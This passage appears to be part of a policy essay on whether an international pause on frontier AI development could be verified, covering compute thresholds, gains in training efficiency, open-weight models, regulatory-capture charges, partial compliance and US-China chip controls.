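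The news prompted an argument about whether an international pause could still be verified. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. One of these, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. If small, unmonitored clusters could exploit them too, publishing the advances would help secret projects. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers hoped.

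Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on the subject, was less worried because McCandlish had said "most" models, so Fable and Mythos may well have needed more. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with a third of that. By that estimate, training a model of Fable 5's strength would still take 30,000 H100s about three months. These are guesses from outside Anthropic, but Nesov has a fair point that the disclosure doesn't show that anyone can train the most dangerous models in a small building. Still, the disclosure suggests that if training methods keep getting three times as efficient every year or so, a threshold that catches such models today will soon miss them.

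Lowering the threshold to keep up also brings in firms with smaller data centres, so the number of parties in the calculation rises from five towards a hundred. A pause would therefore be easiest to enforce soon after it began, and would need more inspectors and more intrusive checks each year.

Open-weight models weaken the checks further. Since nobody can recall existing copies, a developer could avoid the expensive and visible part of training by starting from one and adding reinforcement learning, which may need fewer chips. It could also train on answers from a stronger hosted model, as the Chinese laboratories did with Claude. A ban on publishing new open-weight models would stop the starting point from improving, but it would meet strong opposition. Willison described an open letter defending such models that appeared shortly before "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic didn't sign the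 letter and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### Who would pay for a pause

David Sacks, who had defended the shutdown of Fable 5, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect them from competition, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also found little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. The charge has some merit. Risk assessments and outside audits cost relatively little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but they could put a start-up out of business. A pause on more capable models would also help today's leading companies stay ahead, because competitors would not be allowed to build better ones.

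The rules Amodei proposed would restrict Anthropic as much as any other developer. The waiting period applies to companies that have a much stronger model to delay. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Outsiders can't check this claim, though his disclosure about computing makes it plausible. Suspicion of regulatory capture is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the rules and pay the evaluators, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

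A pause that only some companies obey is a harder problem. Suppose the companies that obey are nine months ahead of one that doesn't. After a six-month pause they are three months ahead, and after a year they are three months behind. In practice the gap would close more slowly, because companies that are behind learn partly by copying the leaders, and there would be nothing new to copy. But if the pause lasted long enough, a company that had refused to stop would have the most capable model, which might be the worst outcome both for safety and for the companies that obeyed.

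The delay also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Amodei entered the field hoping to speed up medical research, and a year without progress could delay treatments by a year. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the pause, and the people who build these models disagree about that. Short, conditional pauses do less harm, but they also give developers less time to fix whatever went wrong.

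A pause that binds those unwilling to join would have to include China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. These aims conflict because a verified pause would require China to declare its advanced chips and let inspectors count them, while the export controls give owners of smuggled chips a strong reason to hide them. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might persuade some owners to come forward. But it would also reward the smugglers, and American officials who have spent years trying to keep those chips out of China would find it hard to accept.
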